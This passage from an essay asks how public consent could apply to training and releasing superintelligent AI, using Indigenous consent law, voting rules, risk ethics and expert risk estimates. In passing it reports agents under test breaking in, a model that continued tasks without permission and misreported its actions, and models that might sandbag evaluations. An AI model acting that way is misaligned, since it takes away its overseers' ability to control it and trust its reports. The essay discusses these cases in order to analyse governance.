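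OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosure. It announced its concern about the Critical rating the day after reaching that conclusion, and it delayed parts of the work.

The stages also overlapped. OpenAI restarted the training run for Astra's successors six days before it released Astra, so a public voting on the release would have been voting on one model while the company was already training the next. Astra's training data included text and other material generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and Axios reports that OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training. Using a model internally is therefore partly a way of developing the next one. If the public refused consent at release, customers would not get the model, but its successor would still benefit from it.

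### Prior or informed

OpenAI learned that Astra might be Critical from tests in the few days before 7 August, after it had trained a version good enough to show to politicians. Before the training run, it could have told the public the run's cost and purpose and what earlier models could do, but not that Astra might be Critical, which mattered most.

The cause is partly technical, because a model's abilities emerge from training rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can say with certainty how a model would act in situations unlike its training. They want to halt the development of superintelligence, so they have reason to stress the uncertainty, but OpenAI's late discovery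 about Astra supports their claim.

If a developer asks for consent before building a model, the public will be poorly informed about what it is agreeing to. Waiting until release would give the public better information, but the consent would no longer be prior because the model would already exist. The information would also be incomplete, since testers can report only the abilities they manage to elicit, and they might miss others if the model can underperform undetected.

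Uncertainty does not always rule out informed consent. Patients agree to operations whose results nobody can guarantee, provided the surgeon explains the risks, and people can answer a conditional question without knowing whether the condition will be met. OpenAI first published its framework for dangerous abilities in December 2023, well before it had a model at the framework's Critical level. It could have asked the public then whether to train a model that might reach that level, and what should happen if it did.

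This works less well when the possible results include human extinction and nobody can estimate how likely that is. The consent standard then puts the burden on the proponent. A people may withhold consent while the information is inadequate, and a public could likewise put off deciding until the developers know more. This is an inference, since the UN Expert Mechanism does not discuss AI. The Statement's demand for a scientific consensus on safety would have a similar effect if the consensus had to come first.

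### Asking at each stage

One compromise is to ask for consent several times, since free, prior and informed consent already requires agreement to each phase of a project. For an AI system, the public might first decide whether to accept a data centre for stated purposes, then whether to allow a training run with tests at fixed intervals, and later whether to allow internal use and release. Each agreement would cover only the next step, and would lapse if a test result crossed a limit that both sides had set in advance.

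OpenAI already uses stopping points of this kind. After the break-in by agents under test, it paused some training for two weeks and held back larger runs for longer. It now requires a model to pass an alignment test before employees can use it, to check whether the model acts as its developers intend. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company scrapped the October release of Astra's successor after internal tests in which the new model sometimes continued a task without asking permission and failed to report accurately what it had done.

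These pauses show that a developer can stop for a few weeks or months and survive commercially. But OpenAI set the standard each time and decided whether the model met it. Staged consent would require somebody outside the company to have the power to say no and access to test results that the company had not selected. For Astra, OpenAI promised tests with government agencies and "select AI safety organizations", which is better than OpenAI testing alone but still lets the company choose the organisations.

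Even with an outside decision-maker, each stage makes the next refusal harder, as the finished turbines did at Fosen. A government that has approved the data centre and the training run will find it hard to forbid the product that was supposed to pay for them.

Small steps can also obscure where they lead, as critics of geoengineering field trials complained. A public might approve every step because none looks dangerous by itself, without ever voting on superintelligence. The consent standard partly addresses this by requiring consent to a project's entire scope, so the first request would have to describe the final goal as well as the first data centre.

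Speed is a more practical problem. Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI first publicly warned about it. India's Supreme Court allowed three months for the village assemblies at Niyamgiri, and Kevin Frazier's proposed panel of citizens would train for three months before choosing anything. At three months each, asking for consent at all five points would add 15 months to a model's development. People who fear superintelligence might welcome the delay, but a company with competitors would not.

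Frequent requests also wear people out, and Indigenous peoples already complain of "consultation fatigue". By 29 September, OpenAI had added appendices to the Astra system card for two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and for a set of always-on agents called dots. The company's summary of Astra's training data covers all later releases in the model's lifecycle, so readers learn nothing new from it when the product changes. A referendum on every release would be absurd. A standing citizens' jury could handle routine releases and leave the largest steps to a general vote, but that would require a rule for deciding which steps are large.

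### Limits set by computing power

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains a possible rule. It measures a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation by a computer. The total indicates the size of the run, and the treaty sorts runs into three bands:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros), training is forbidden.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval from the treaty's authorities, who also monitor the run.
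- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no permission.

The upper limit is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which the treaty's drafters describe as near the frontier in 2025, took about four and five times as much computation as the limit allows. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale.

A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the limits by locating existing AI chips, tracking new ones and inspecting how their owners use them. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, so 16 of them running at full speed would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. (These times are calculated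 from the chip's specifications, not taken from the treaty.) A secret run above the upper limit would therefore be slow unless somebody hid many more chips.

The drafters intended the upper limit as a ban, but it could also mark when a developer has to ask for consent. A company decides how many chips to use before it starts a run, so it knows the run's approximate size before it can know the model's abilities. Outsiders can check the size without trusting the company's judgement about danger. The limit would also give "prior" a fairly exact meaning. A cluster of 100,000 chips as fast as the H100 would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours at full speed, and even a much less efficient run would probably pass it within a day. For a project on Astra's scale, the developer would therefore have to ask before starting the run.

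The amount of computation is only a proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and that better algorithms steadily increase what a given amount of computation can achieve. The treaty therefore also restricts some AI research and allows its members to change the thresholds. Over time, a fixed limit would miss a growing number of dangerous models, and it would also catch some harmless ones. Catching a harmless model does less harm if the result is a vote and not a ban, so computing power may be a better trigger for consent than for prohibition, although the missed models would be just as dangerous in either case.

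The treaty would not give the public a say. A council initially made up of the United States and China would govern it, and the halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely. That condition corresponds to the Statement's demand for a scientific consensus, but not to its demand for public buy-in. To turn the halt into a consent rule, the members would have to make public agreement a further condition for lifting it.

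### Duties to notify the authorities

Existing law already uses computing power to decide when a developer must notify a regulator. Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. A company planning a very large run may therefore have to give notice before training begins, which is closer to "prior" than a report at release. The Act's threshold is ten times the draft treaty's upper limit.

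The Act also requires a public summary of a model's training data. OpenAI last updated the summary for Astra on 2 September, the day before it put the model on the EU market. The summary describes sources such as web pages and licensed archives but does not assess the model's risks, so it would have been little help to a voter worried about cyberattacks.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, requires developers to publish a report on a new model by the time they release it. Large developers must also send a state office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Few other legal duties cover the period before release. But Astra was released less than a month after its first public warning, so a quarterly summary could easily arrive after the decision it concerned.

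The Decoder reported around the beginning of August that a planned framework would require companies to submit models to the US government before public release, and that Astra would be the first to go through it. The White House accord of late September added only voluntary commitments.

Telling officials about a model is much weaker than asking the public to agree to it. Neither the EU's notice nor California's reports make public agreement a condition of training or release. Notification still helps prepare for consent, because the public cannot vote on a training run that nobody outside the company knows about. If developers had to notify the Commission well before training, and the Commission published the notices, citizens would at least know when to object.

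### Whether agreement can be free

A public might agree to a system only because it expects a rival to build one anyway. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A voter who believes this may conclude that refusing would change only who builds superintelligence.

Hard circumstances do not always make a choice unfree. A patient who accepts surgery to avoid death has still consented, and the surgeon did not cause the illness. AI developers differ from the surgeon because each contributes to the competition it cites as a reason to continue. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem and mention Elon Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. If every company gives that reason, the companies seeking the public's consent are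 together creating the pressure to consent. The UN Expert Mechanism's definition of "free" covers indirect as well as direct obstacles to a people's will, and this pressure could reasonably count as an indirect one.

The rivalry argument also depends on facts that an independent party should check before a vote. If a company exaggerates how close its rivals are, it is manipulating voters, which the consent standard forbids. Even if the six-month estimate is right, a public may value the delay or prefer not to share responsibility for the result.

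An enforceable treaty would make refusal more effective and so make agreement freer, but not equally for everyone. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to draw in reluctant countries with benefits such as access to computing infrastructure, and with economic sanctions if necessary. Citizens of a small country might then have little real choice about joining a treaty that protects other people's freedom to refuse.

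## Whose consent: a majority, a minority or every people

The value of a freedom to refuse depends on whose refusal counts. The consent standard exists largely to restrain majorities, while the public buy-in called for in the Statement on Superintelligence relies on a majority. They differ because they respond to different threats. An Indigenous people usually needs a right to refuse because a much larger population, acting through its government, wants to use its land. The Statement's signatories fear what a few companies may do, and they look to the larger population to restrain those companies.

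If India had put the Niyamgiri mine to a vote across Odisha, the Dongria Kondh would have been a tiny minority in a state of more than 40 million, however strongly they objected. They would be just as outnumbered in a public vote on AI. The consent standard also offers nothing to a national majority that opposes a company's plans, because it applies to Indigenous peoples and most majorities are not Indigenous.

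### One vote under five rules

Anyone who wants the public's consent has to choose a rule for counting the answers, and the outcome can depend on that rule. Suppose the world has 1,000 voters in three countries, and a company in the North wants to train a superintelligence. Its data centre would take cooling water from a river that the River people, an Indigenous people in the North, depend on. The Hill people, an Indigenous people in the East, live far from the site but believe that nobody should make a mind greater than a human one. Everybody votes, and a majority means more than half.

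| Country | People | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Northerners | 400 | 170 |
| North | River people | 5 | 25 |
| East | Easterners | 175 | 105 |
| East | Hill people | 8 | 12 |
| South | Southerners | 52 | 48 |
| All | | 640 | 360 |

The same ballots approve the project under two of the rules and stop it under the other three.

| Rule | Result | Who is overruled | Fewest voters who could block |
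|---|---|---|---|
| Every individual must agree | Refused | The 640 supporters | 1 |
| A majority of the world | Approved | The 360 opponents | 500 |
| A majority in each country | Approved | The 360 opponents, including most River and Hill people | 50, in the South |
| A majority in each people | Refused | The 640 supporters | 10, among the Hill people |
| A majority of the world, plus a veto for groups specially affected | Refused by the River people | The 640 supporters | 15, among the River people |

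Under a world majority, every vote counts equally, but 501 voters in the North could approve the project against the wishes of everybody else. Counting by country protects the South from this. It doesn't protect the River people, whose 25 votes against are outweighed by the North's large majority in favour. It also lets a few southerners block the project. If two of the South's supporters changed their minds, the South would be tied and the project would fail, although 638 of the 1,000 voters still wanted it.

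Counting each people separately comes closest to the consent standard, although a real Indigenous people would choose its own way of deciding and might not hold a ballot at all. But unanimous agreement becomes less likely as the number of groups grows. If the 193 member countries of the United Nations each had a 99% chance of agreeing, and decided independently, the chance that all of them agreed would be about 14%. With 5,000 peoples, each 99.9% likely to agree, it would be less than 1%. These figures are only illustrations, because real countries and peoples influence one another. Still, requiring every one of thousands of groups to agree is close to a permanent ban, and anyone who proposes such a rule should defend it as a near-ban.

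The special veto avoids that problem, but the result depends on who counts as specially affected. If the company moved its data centre away from the river, the River people would lose their veto and the project would go ahead, even though 25 of them had voted against superintelligence itself. The veto would have protected only their water. Lawmakers could broaden the definition to include people who would lose a small language or a religious tradition. The Hill people might then qualify too, and the rule would begin to resemble a veto for every people.

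### Whether yes and no should count equally

The 640 supporters could complain that three of the five rules let a minority defeat them. *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo* (Munger and Vanberg, 2021) explains a theorem by the mathematician Kenneth May that makes this complaint precise. When a group chooses between two options, simple majority is the only method that treats both options alike, treats all voters alike, and lets one more vote break a tie. Under a two-thirds rule, two voters out of five can preserve the status quo but cannot change it.

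Critics conclude that requiring more than a majority gives people who like things as they are too much power over everyone else. Munger and Vanberg accept that this is a serious challenge, but reply that the critics then need a measure of legitimacy that doesn't depend on people's agreement, and that such a measure is equally hard to supply.

Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, argues that a universal right of consent is impossible because people can't avoid being vulnerable to the authority of others. A government that does nothing has also made a choice, and somebody may suffer from it. Rae points out that under a unanimity rule he could refuse to give up his twenty-seventh fur coat while another person's sick child went hungry.

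Rae's objection is strong for gene drives against malaria, and it would be strong for superintelligence too if it could cure diseases that kill millions. But May's theorem does not account for whether a choice can be reversed. People who vote against building a superintelligence can vote again next year, but they may be unable to undo building one. That is a good reason to require more than half the votes. It falls well short of justifying a veto for every voter, because the deaths of patients during a delay would also be irreversible.

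### Hansson and the society of stalemates

Sven Ove Hansson, on whom Häggström draws, has the best-known argument against requiring every individual's consent. Almost everything people do puts somebody else at slight risk. Hansson (2004) observes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that if actual consent were necessary, anyone in a town could veto a stranger's driving there, and the stranger could veto that person's coal fire. The result would be "a society of stalemates".

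Hansson thinks the total of benefits and risks is not the only thing that matters. He imagines a gas leak in a factory. A repairman can stop it but has a 90% chance of dying. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one in 1,000 chance of dying. On average, ten neighbours would die, so sending the repairman minimises the expected number of deaths. Hansson thinks a rational decision-maker could still refuse to send him, because sending him would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. If everyone voted out of self-interest, the repairman would lose by 10,000 votes to one, which is roughly the danger that the consent standard guards against.

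Hansson's own solution begins with a right not to be exposed to risk by others, then looks for conditions that override it. A benefit to somebody else is not enough, because that would allow anyone to be sacrificed for the majority. Requiring each risk to benefit the person who bears it would be too strict, because it would stop strangers from driving. But people can exchange risks. For example, someone may live near a factory whose product she never buys, while the things she does buy come from a factory that pollutes another town. Hansson therefore allows a risk if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that benefits the person who bears it. He also requires the system to be equitable, since otherwise a protected upper class could leave all the dangerous work to people who were only slightly better off than they would be outside society.

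The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* describes finding a compromise between two extremes as a major challenge. If only the total gain counts, individuals lose their rights, and if each person has to gain, minorities can prevent social progress.

Hansson's argument defeats the first rule in the table, because among eight billion people somebody will always refuse. It is much weaker against vetoes for countries or peoples. The stalemate he describes comes from millions of everyday acts, whereas only a few companies could build a superintelligence, and most of social life would continue without one. He also notes that extreme outcomes, such as nuclear war, can't be averaged out over many decisions the way road deaths can.

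Superintelligence would also have trouble meeting Hansson's own condition. Drivers impose similar risks on one another, but a farmer in Malawi imposes no comparable risk on an AI company in California. The company would have to show that the farmer stood to gain on balance and would get a fair share of the benefits. Hansson's condition does not settle who should judge whether the company had shown this, so it leaves open whose agreement counts.

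### What Buchanan and Tullock would choose

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock ask how many members of a group a rational person would require to agree before the group acts. Their answer is the number that minimizes the sum of two costs. External costs are the losses that a person expects from other people's decisions. They fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because nobody would agree to be harmed. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise as more people have to agree, very steeply near unanimity, when every voter can hold out for most of the gains. In a large group, the bargaining costs "might approach infinity".

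A formula that is not Buchanan and Tullock's own illustrates the balance. Let *q* be the share of the group that a rule allows the others to overrule, *H* the harm that a person expects if any one member can act for everyone, and *b* the basic cost of bargaining. If external costs are *H* × *q* and decision costs are *b* ÷ *q*, their total is lowest when *q* is the square root of *b* ÷ *H*. When *H* is four times *b*, *q* is one half, which is majority rule. When *H* is 400 times *b*, *q* is one twentieth, so 950 of the 1,000 voters must agree.

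Buchanan and Tullock similarly conclude, without the formula, that people who may suffer severe damage will accept only a rule that works almost like unanimity. Their example is a town's zoning board, which may need nearly all the neighbouring owners to agree before it changes the permitted use of a plot. Only the neighbours have this power, much as only the River people have a veto under the fifth rule.

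Buchanan and Tullock also examine a rule under which any single member of a group can commit all the others. If anyone could order street repairs at public expense, people would order far too many, because each would get the full benefit of a repair and pay only a fraction of its cost. They expect people to suffer more under this rule than under a dictator. AI development today resembles this rule (an inference from their model), because any company with enough chips can start a project that puts everybody at risk while keeping much of the profit.

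A single licensed developer would avoid this problem but might harm others. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter, explains that dictatorship is the most efficient rule only if one ignores the harm the dictator may do.

Buchanan and Tullock's defence of majority rule is less convincing for superintelligence. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, they argue that everyone might agree in advance to let majorities make later decisions, since nobody knows who will win or lose each vote. Over many votes, easier bargaining would outweigh the occasional defeat. But the River people, with 30 of the North's 600 voters, know which side they will be on when the majority wants their river. If a decision ends in extinction, the losers have no later votes to win. The world's population has also never agreed, unanimously or otherwise, to let a world majority decide anything.

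Compensation could make agreement easier. In the same chapter, Buchanan and Tullock suppose that a factory's smoke harms its neighbours. If the harm is greater than the cost of preventing it, everyone should be able to agree on some scheme in which the neighbours help to pay for cleaner equipment. An AI company could likewise pay the River people for their water, if they were willing to sell. It couldn't compensate people for extinction, because no one would be alive to receive the payment.

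Liberty Matters' *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* (2015) distinguishes two meanings of unanimity. Under the first, any group of people who agree among themselves may go ahead. Under the second, the whole political community must authorise what they do. The essay regards Buchanan and Tullock's choice of the second as a mistake, though not an absurd one. An AI developer could rely on the first to argue that its investors, staff and customers have all agreed and that no one else needs to. That kind of agreement is fine for a club whose members bear the consequences or can resign, but people outside an AI company would share the risk of a superintelligence and could not move somewhere safe from it.

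### Technology as a social experiment

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, approaches the problem through medical ethics. Nobody fully knows what a new technology will do until people use it, so he regards its introduction as an experiment on society. His 2016 framework for experimental technology sets sixteen conditions for an acceptable experiment. Among other things, the people in charge should contain the risks, increase the scale gradually, and be able and willing to stop.

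He asks that the people affected have information and some influence over the experiment, that democratically legitimate institutions approve it, and that people can withdraw. He also wants special protection for vulnerable people. He sets these conditions instead of requiring informed consent from each person, which is poorly suited to experiments whose effects are unknown and fall on whole groups.

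Majority rule looks inadequate when compared with consent in medicine, because a majority of patients can't enrol the others in a drug trial. However, some trials treat whole villages at once and rely partly on the community's agreement, as Target Malaria did with its mosquitoes. Medical ethics therefore supports collective consent in some circumstances, but researchers are expected to justify the loss of individual choice.

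One objection is that if every new technology is an experiment, the word "experiment" means little. Smartphones were an experiment in this sense, and few people think their makers needed permission. Van de Poel's conditions answer much of this objection, because they are easier to meet for a product that people can stop using. A superintelligence would probably fail the condition about withdrawal, and nobody can yet promise to contain it. His framework gives good reasons not to start the experiment, but it is less useful for deciding whose approval would be enough. A parliament can approve an experiment on its own citizens, but no equivalent institution exists for the whole world.

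### Whether the justification transfers

These theories apply to anyone who faces a risk, but the consent standard has a more specific history. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples describes the UN Declaration as combining remedial rights with ongoing ones. Humanity as a whole has no shared history of dispossession, so only the ongoing rights could plausibly extend to everyone.

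Free, prior and informed consent fits the general public poorly. According to the Expert Mechanism, it consists of three rights that a people must have together: to be consulted, to participate, and to have its lands, territories and resources. Most citizens have no collective territory that a training run would affect. The Expert Mechanism also traces Indigenous peoples' right to participate in decisions to every citizen's right to "take part in the conduct of public affairs" under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Declaration adapts this right for peoples whom states have excluded from public life and whose institutions they have ignored or abolished. On this account, the general public already has the right to vote and take part in politics, and needs no separate right of consent.

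If past dispossession and self-determination are the whole justification for free, prior and informed consent, the consequences for AI are rather odd. Parliaments could decide about superintelligence for the general public, but Indigenous peoples would keep a separate right to consent, even to measures that affect everyone, if the effect on them was serious enough. The Hill people could demand that the East obtain their consent, while the 48 southerners who voted against the project could only vote again. The distinction is defensible, because the southerners have a state of their own and the Hill people live under somebody else's. The East could try to override the Hill people's refusal under article 46 of the Declaration, which allows some limits on the rights it declares to protect the rights of others.

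The general right to self-determination applies more widely. Even if the United Kingdom was correct in 2007 that the Indigenous version is a separate right, the people of the South could still use the general right to argue that a company in the North must not decide their future for them. This argument supports counting consent by country, but it gives less help to a minority within a country. It would also extend the law considerably, since states often do things at home that affect other countries, such as burning coal, without asking for their consent.

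The other justification is that nobody should impose grave harm on people who have not agreed to it. This also has a basis in the consent standard, because the Expert Mechanism requires consent for matters of "fundamental importance" to a people's rights, survival, dignity and well-being. If survival is the reason for requiring consent, a project that threatens everyone would seem to need the consent of humanity as a whole.

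The harm argument also gives a reason to trust majorities more than the consent standard does. A voter elsewhere in Odisha could approve the Niyamgiri mine without losing a home, a stream or a god. A voter who approves a superintelligence risks her own life along with everybody else's, so she has a strong motive to be careful. A minority needs a veto mainly when a majority can pass the harm on to it. (This argument is an inference from the cases, not one that the UN experts make.)

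The argument holds for extinction but not for the other effects of superintelligence. The developer's country might gain military dominance over its neighbours. Some workers would lose their livelihoods while shareholders grew rich. Peoples with small languages might lose them sooner than others would lose theirs. Even the risk of extinction looks different to an elderly patient hoping for a cure than to a parent hoping her children will live long lives. A majority could therefore share the risk of extinction with a minority but leave the minority to bear most of the other harms.

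The harm argument implies that everyone who bears the risk should have a say, and that groups harmed disproportionately need something stronger. The argument is especially strong for people in countries without AI developers. American voters can at least elect a Congress with the power to ban superintelligence in the United States, but most of the people an American company might endanger would have no vote even in an American election fought over AI.

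### What the law already gives the public

Two treaties give the general public rights over decisions that affect the environment, although neither gives it a right to refuse. The Aarhus Convention of 1998, which European states negotiated through the United Nations, covers most of Europe and some countries beyond it. The Escazú Agreement of 2018, in force since 2021, covers the Latin American and Caribbean states that have ratified it. Both guarantee access to information, participation in decisions and access to justice on environmental matters.

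- People can obtain environmental information from public authorities.
- They can take part in certain decisions, such as permits for large industrial projects.
- They can go to court or another review body if an authority violates these rights.

The Aarhus Convention comes close to the consent standard on timing, because authorities have to let the public participate early, when all options are still open. But they need only take "due account" of what people say, and the Escazú Agreement likewise requires "due consideration". An authority that listens carefully, explains its reasons and approves the project anyway has complied with both treaties. The public is consulted but cannot refuse, much like Colombian towns after the Constitutional Court ruled out local vetoes over mining.

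The Escazú Agreement requires states to respect their existing obligations to Indigenous peoples when they carry it out. A state bound by Convention 169 therefore can't substitute an ordinary public hearing for the consultation with Indigenous peoples that the Convention requires. The Agreement also requires states to protect people who defend the environment, which matters in a region where opponents of mines have been murdered.

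Both treaties cover AI mainly through the facilities built for it. The Aarhus Convention lists large power stations among the projects that require public participation, so a gas plant built to supply a data centre could qualify. A training run inside an existing data centre probably would not, even if the model it produced were far more dangerous than the plant. Governments could extend the treaties' rights to training runs without deciding whether the public should have a veto. Citizens would then have information and access to a court before the model existed.

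The Aarhus Convention also forbids discrimination by citizenship, nationality or domicile. People who live across a border from a planned power station can therefore claim the same rights to information, participation and review as the host country's citizens. If the same principle applied to a training run that might affect every country, foreigners would have a right to be heard, but the developer's government could still decide against them.

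## Whether the largest risks need the strongest consent

On the sliding scale, greater harm calls for stronger consent. A superintelligence might end human life, so it would seem to need stronger consent than any dam or mine.

### The scale, factor by factor

The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples judges an impact partly by its scale and duration. The Niyamgiri mine threatened the home of about 8,000 Dongria Kondh, and the Fosen wind farms took winter pasture from six families. A superintelligence that nobody could control would endanger about eight billion people. If it caused human extinction, the harm would be permanent, while the payments at Roan, one of the Fosen wind farms, run until 2043.

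A proponent has to disclose how reversible a project is, and remedies depend on this, although reversibility is not a separate factor on the scale. A company can take down turbines, and a state can return land. A state that overrides a refusal must provide compensation and remedies for any rights it has violated, although the experts concede that it may be "difficult or impossible" to put a price on injuries to human life. No state could meet this condition after human extinction, because nobody would be left to receive a remedy.

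The remaining factor is the threat to survival. Under the Saramaka judgment, no public benefit can justify denying a people's physical or cultural survival. Human extinction would deny both to everyone. On this argument, superintelligence needs the strongest form of consent, and no government may override a refusal.

Regulation of other dangers supports this. Scher and colleagues observe that governments impose strict safeguards, for example in the nuclear industry, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely than a 10% chance of extinction and put millions of times fewer lives at stake. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many risk-governance frameworks class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable".

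### Likely harms and possible ones

The scale was designed for foreseeable harms. The Expert Mechanism requires consent when a project is "likely" to have a significant, direct impact, and a company planning an open-pit mine knows that it will destroy the hilltop. A 10% chance of extinction does not make extinction likely in the ordinary sense of the word, so a government could argue that it only has to consult people about the risk, not obtain their consent.

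Some such dangers turn out to be imaginary. Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, physicists on the project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Häggström recounts that three of them studied the problem and found ignition very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead, and scientists now know that ignition was impossible. A worldwide vote on the test would have been about a danger that did not exist, though nobody could have told voters that with certainty.

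Still, the literal reading of "likely" has two weaknesses. Article 29 of the Declaration, on hazardous materials, applies however improbable a leak is, so the consent standard covers some grave harms that will probably never happen. More importantly, as Häggström argues, even a successful superintelligence would transform society, so its impact would be significant in any case. The case for asking people therefore does not depend on estimates of extinction risk, though those estimates matter for whether superintelligence belongs at the top of the scale, where no benefit can justify an override.

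### What the experts estimate

The surveys and forecasts below come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, and IDM. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports an estimate that Geoffrey Hinton gave to the BBC.

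| Who answered | The event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, in 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| A forecasting tournament, in 2022 | Human extinction from AI this century | About 3% |
| Concerned experts in a group of 22 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics in the same group | The same | 0.12% |
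| Hubinger, in September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | More than 10% |
| Hinton, in September 2026 | The same | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |

The concerned experts' figure is more than 160 times the sceptics'. Part of the gap between estimates comes from the wording of the questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean extinction or a permanent loss of power, and that estimates depend on how hard people assume AI will be to control. It reports individual estimates ranging from effectively zero to near certainty. In the 2023 survey, the mean is three times the median because some researchers gave very high figures.

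A voter deciding whether to allow superintelligence would need to know the risk if somebody builds it. Most of these questions don't assume it will be built, so a very low answer could partly reflect a belief that superintelligence is far off. The 2023 survey also asked about outcomes if AI outperforms humans at all tasks, and Scher and colleagues report that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, in that case.

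No group's record settles the matter. The sceptics were mainly "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate prediction, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says that this record covers short time horizons. The organisers chose the 22 participants because they disagreed, so neither group's figure is an average of expert opinion. Hubinger knows the technology well, but the Financial Express article *‘AI could kill all humans’* stresses that he was giving a personal view and that he rates the risk from today's models as low.

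People who volunteer to hear about the subject are even more worried. Before a Harvard event on AI risk began, the audience's median answer was about 50%. A citizens' panel that relied on volunteers could be just as unrepresentative.

Other researchers reject the exercise. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that a scientific claim must be open to disproof. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts a common scenario in which an AI makes a deadly virus. He compares the work to building a Lego model without instructions, when one misplaced piece makes the model collapse. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that an AI could trick a person into making the virus, since scientists already ask AI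 which experiments to run.

Xing's objection is a good reason to doubt that the danger is close, but it concerns only one route to extinction. Khlaaf is right that nobody can test a probability of extinction in advance, but this applies to an estimate of 0.12% as much as to one of 20%. If every estimate is worthless, the risk is unknown rather than low. Hinton, who gave the 10% estimate, also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Häggström concludes that developers should have to show, before release, that the risk is small.

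### Expected deaths at two probabilities

With eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths. The sceptics' 0.12% means 9.6 million, though this is probably too high for extinction alone, because their question covered any existential catastrophe. Häggström does the same calculation for a one-in-a-million chance and gets 8,000 expected deaths, about the population of the Dongria Kondh.

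Häggström does not think such a calculation can settle the question. It multiplies a very small probability by a very large loss, and decision theorists have long disagreed about whether that is sound. The result also depends heavily on which people are counted. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people (ten thousand trillion) could still live on Earth. If they are included, a one-in-a-million risk means ten billion expected deaths. With still larger estimates of the future population, even the tiny chance that crossing a street sets off a global catastrophe would look intolerable.

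The calculation also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of one person in ten, although the second disaster would leave survivors to rebuild. It doesn't account for consent, since the total is 800 million whether the whole world voted for the project or a single company chose it in secret. It also leaves out the lives that a superintelligence might save.

### The cost of delay

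Bostrom did much to establish extinction as a subject of academic study, so his latest work surprised some of his admirers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he rejects the comparison that Roman Yampolskiy and others have made between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He compares it instead to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

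His simplest model assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Let *x* be the chance that it kills everyone immediately. Building it raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If it added only 20 years of life expectancy, the limit would be about 33%.

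Bostrom accepts that few people would risk immediate death on a coin flip to double their remaining years, so he also counts each extra year for less than the one before. In the simplest model, this adjustment lowers the limit on acceptable risk only to about 93% (calculated from his figures, without discounting distant years).

When he allows for waiting, he finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high. He favours moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers learn fastest once they can study the actual system.

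Whether delaying a superintelligence would save lives overall depends on which estimate of the risk is right. Suppose, very generously, that a superintelligence would end all ordinary deaths on the day it was launched. Hubinger's estimate implies 800 million expected deaths, which equal nearly 13 years of ordinary deaths. The sceptics' figure implies 9.6 million, or about eight weeks. If the sceptics are right, a delay of more than about eight weeks would lose more lives than it saved, even if it removed the whole risk. If Hubinger is right, 15 months of staged public votes would save as many lives as they lost by cutting the risk by about one percentage point.

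Bostrom warns that a pause may push development into less scrupulous countries or military programmes, require an oppressive apparatus to enforce, or become permanent. These objections apply to any consent rule that stops development for an uncertain period.

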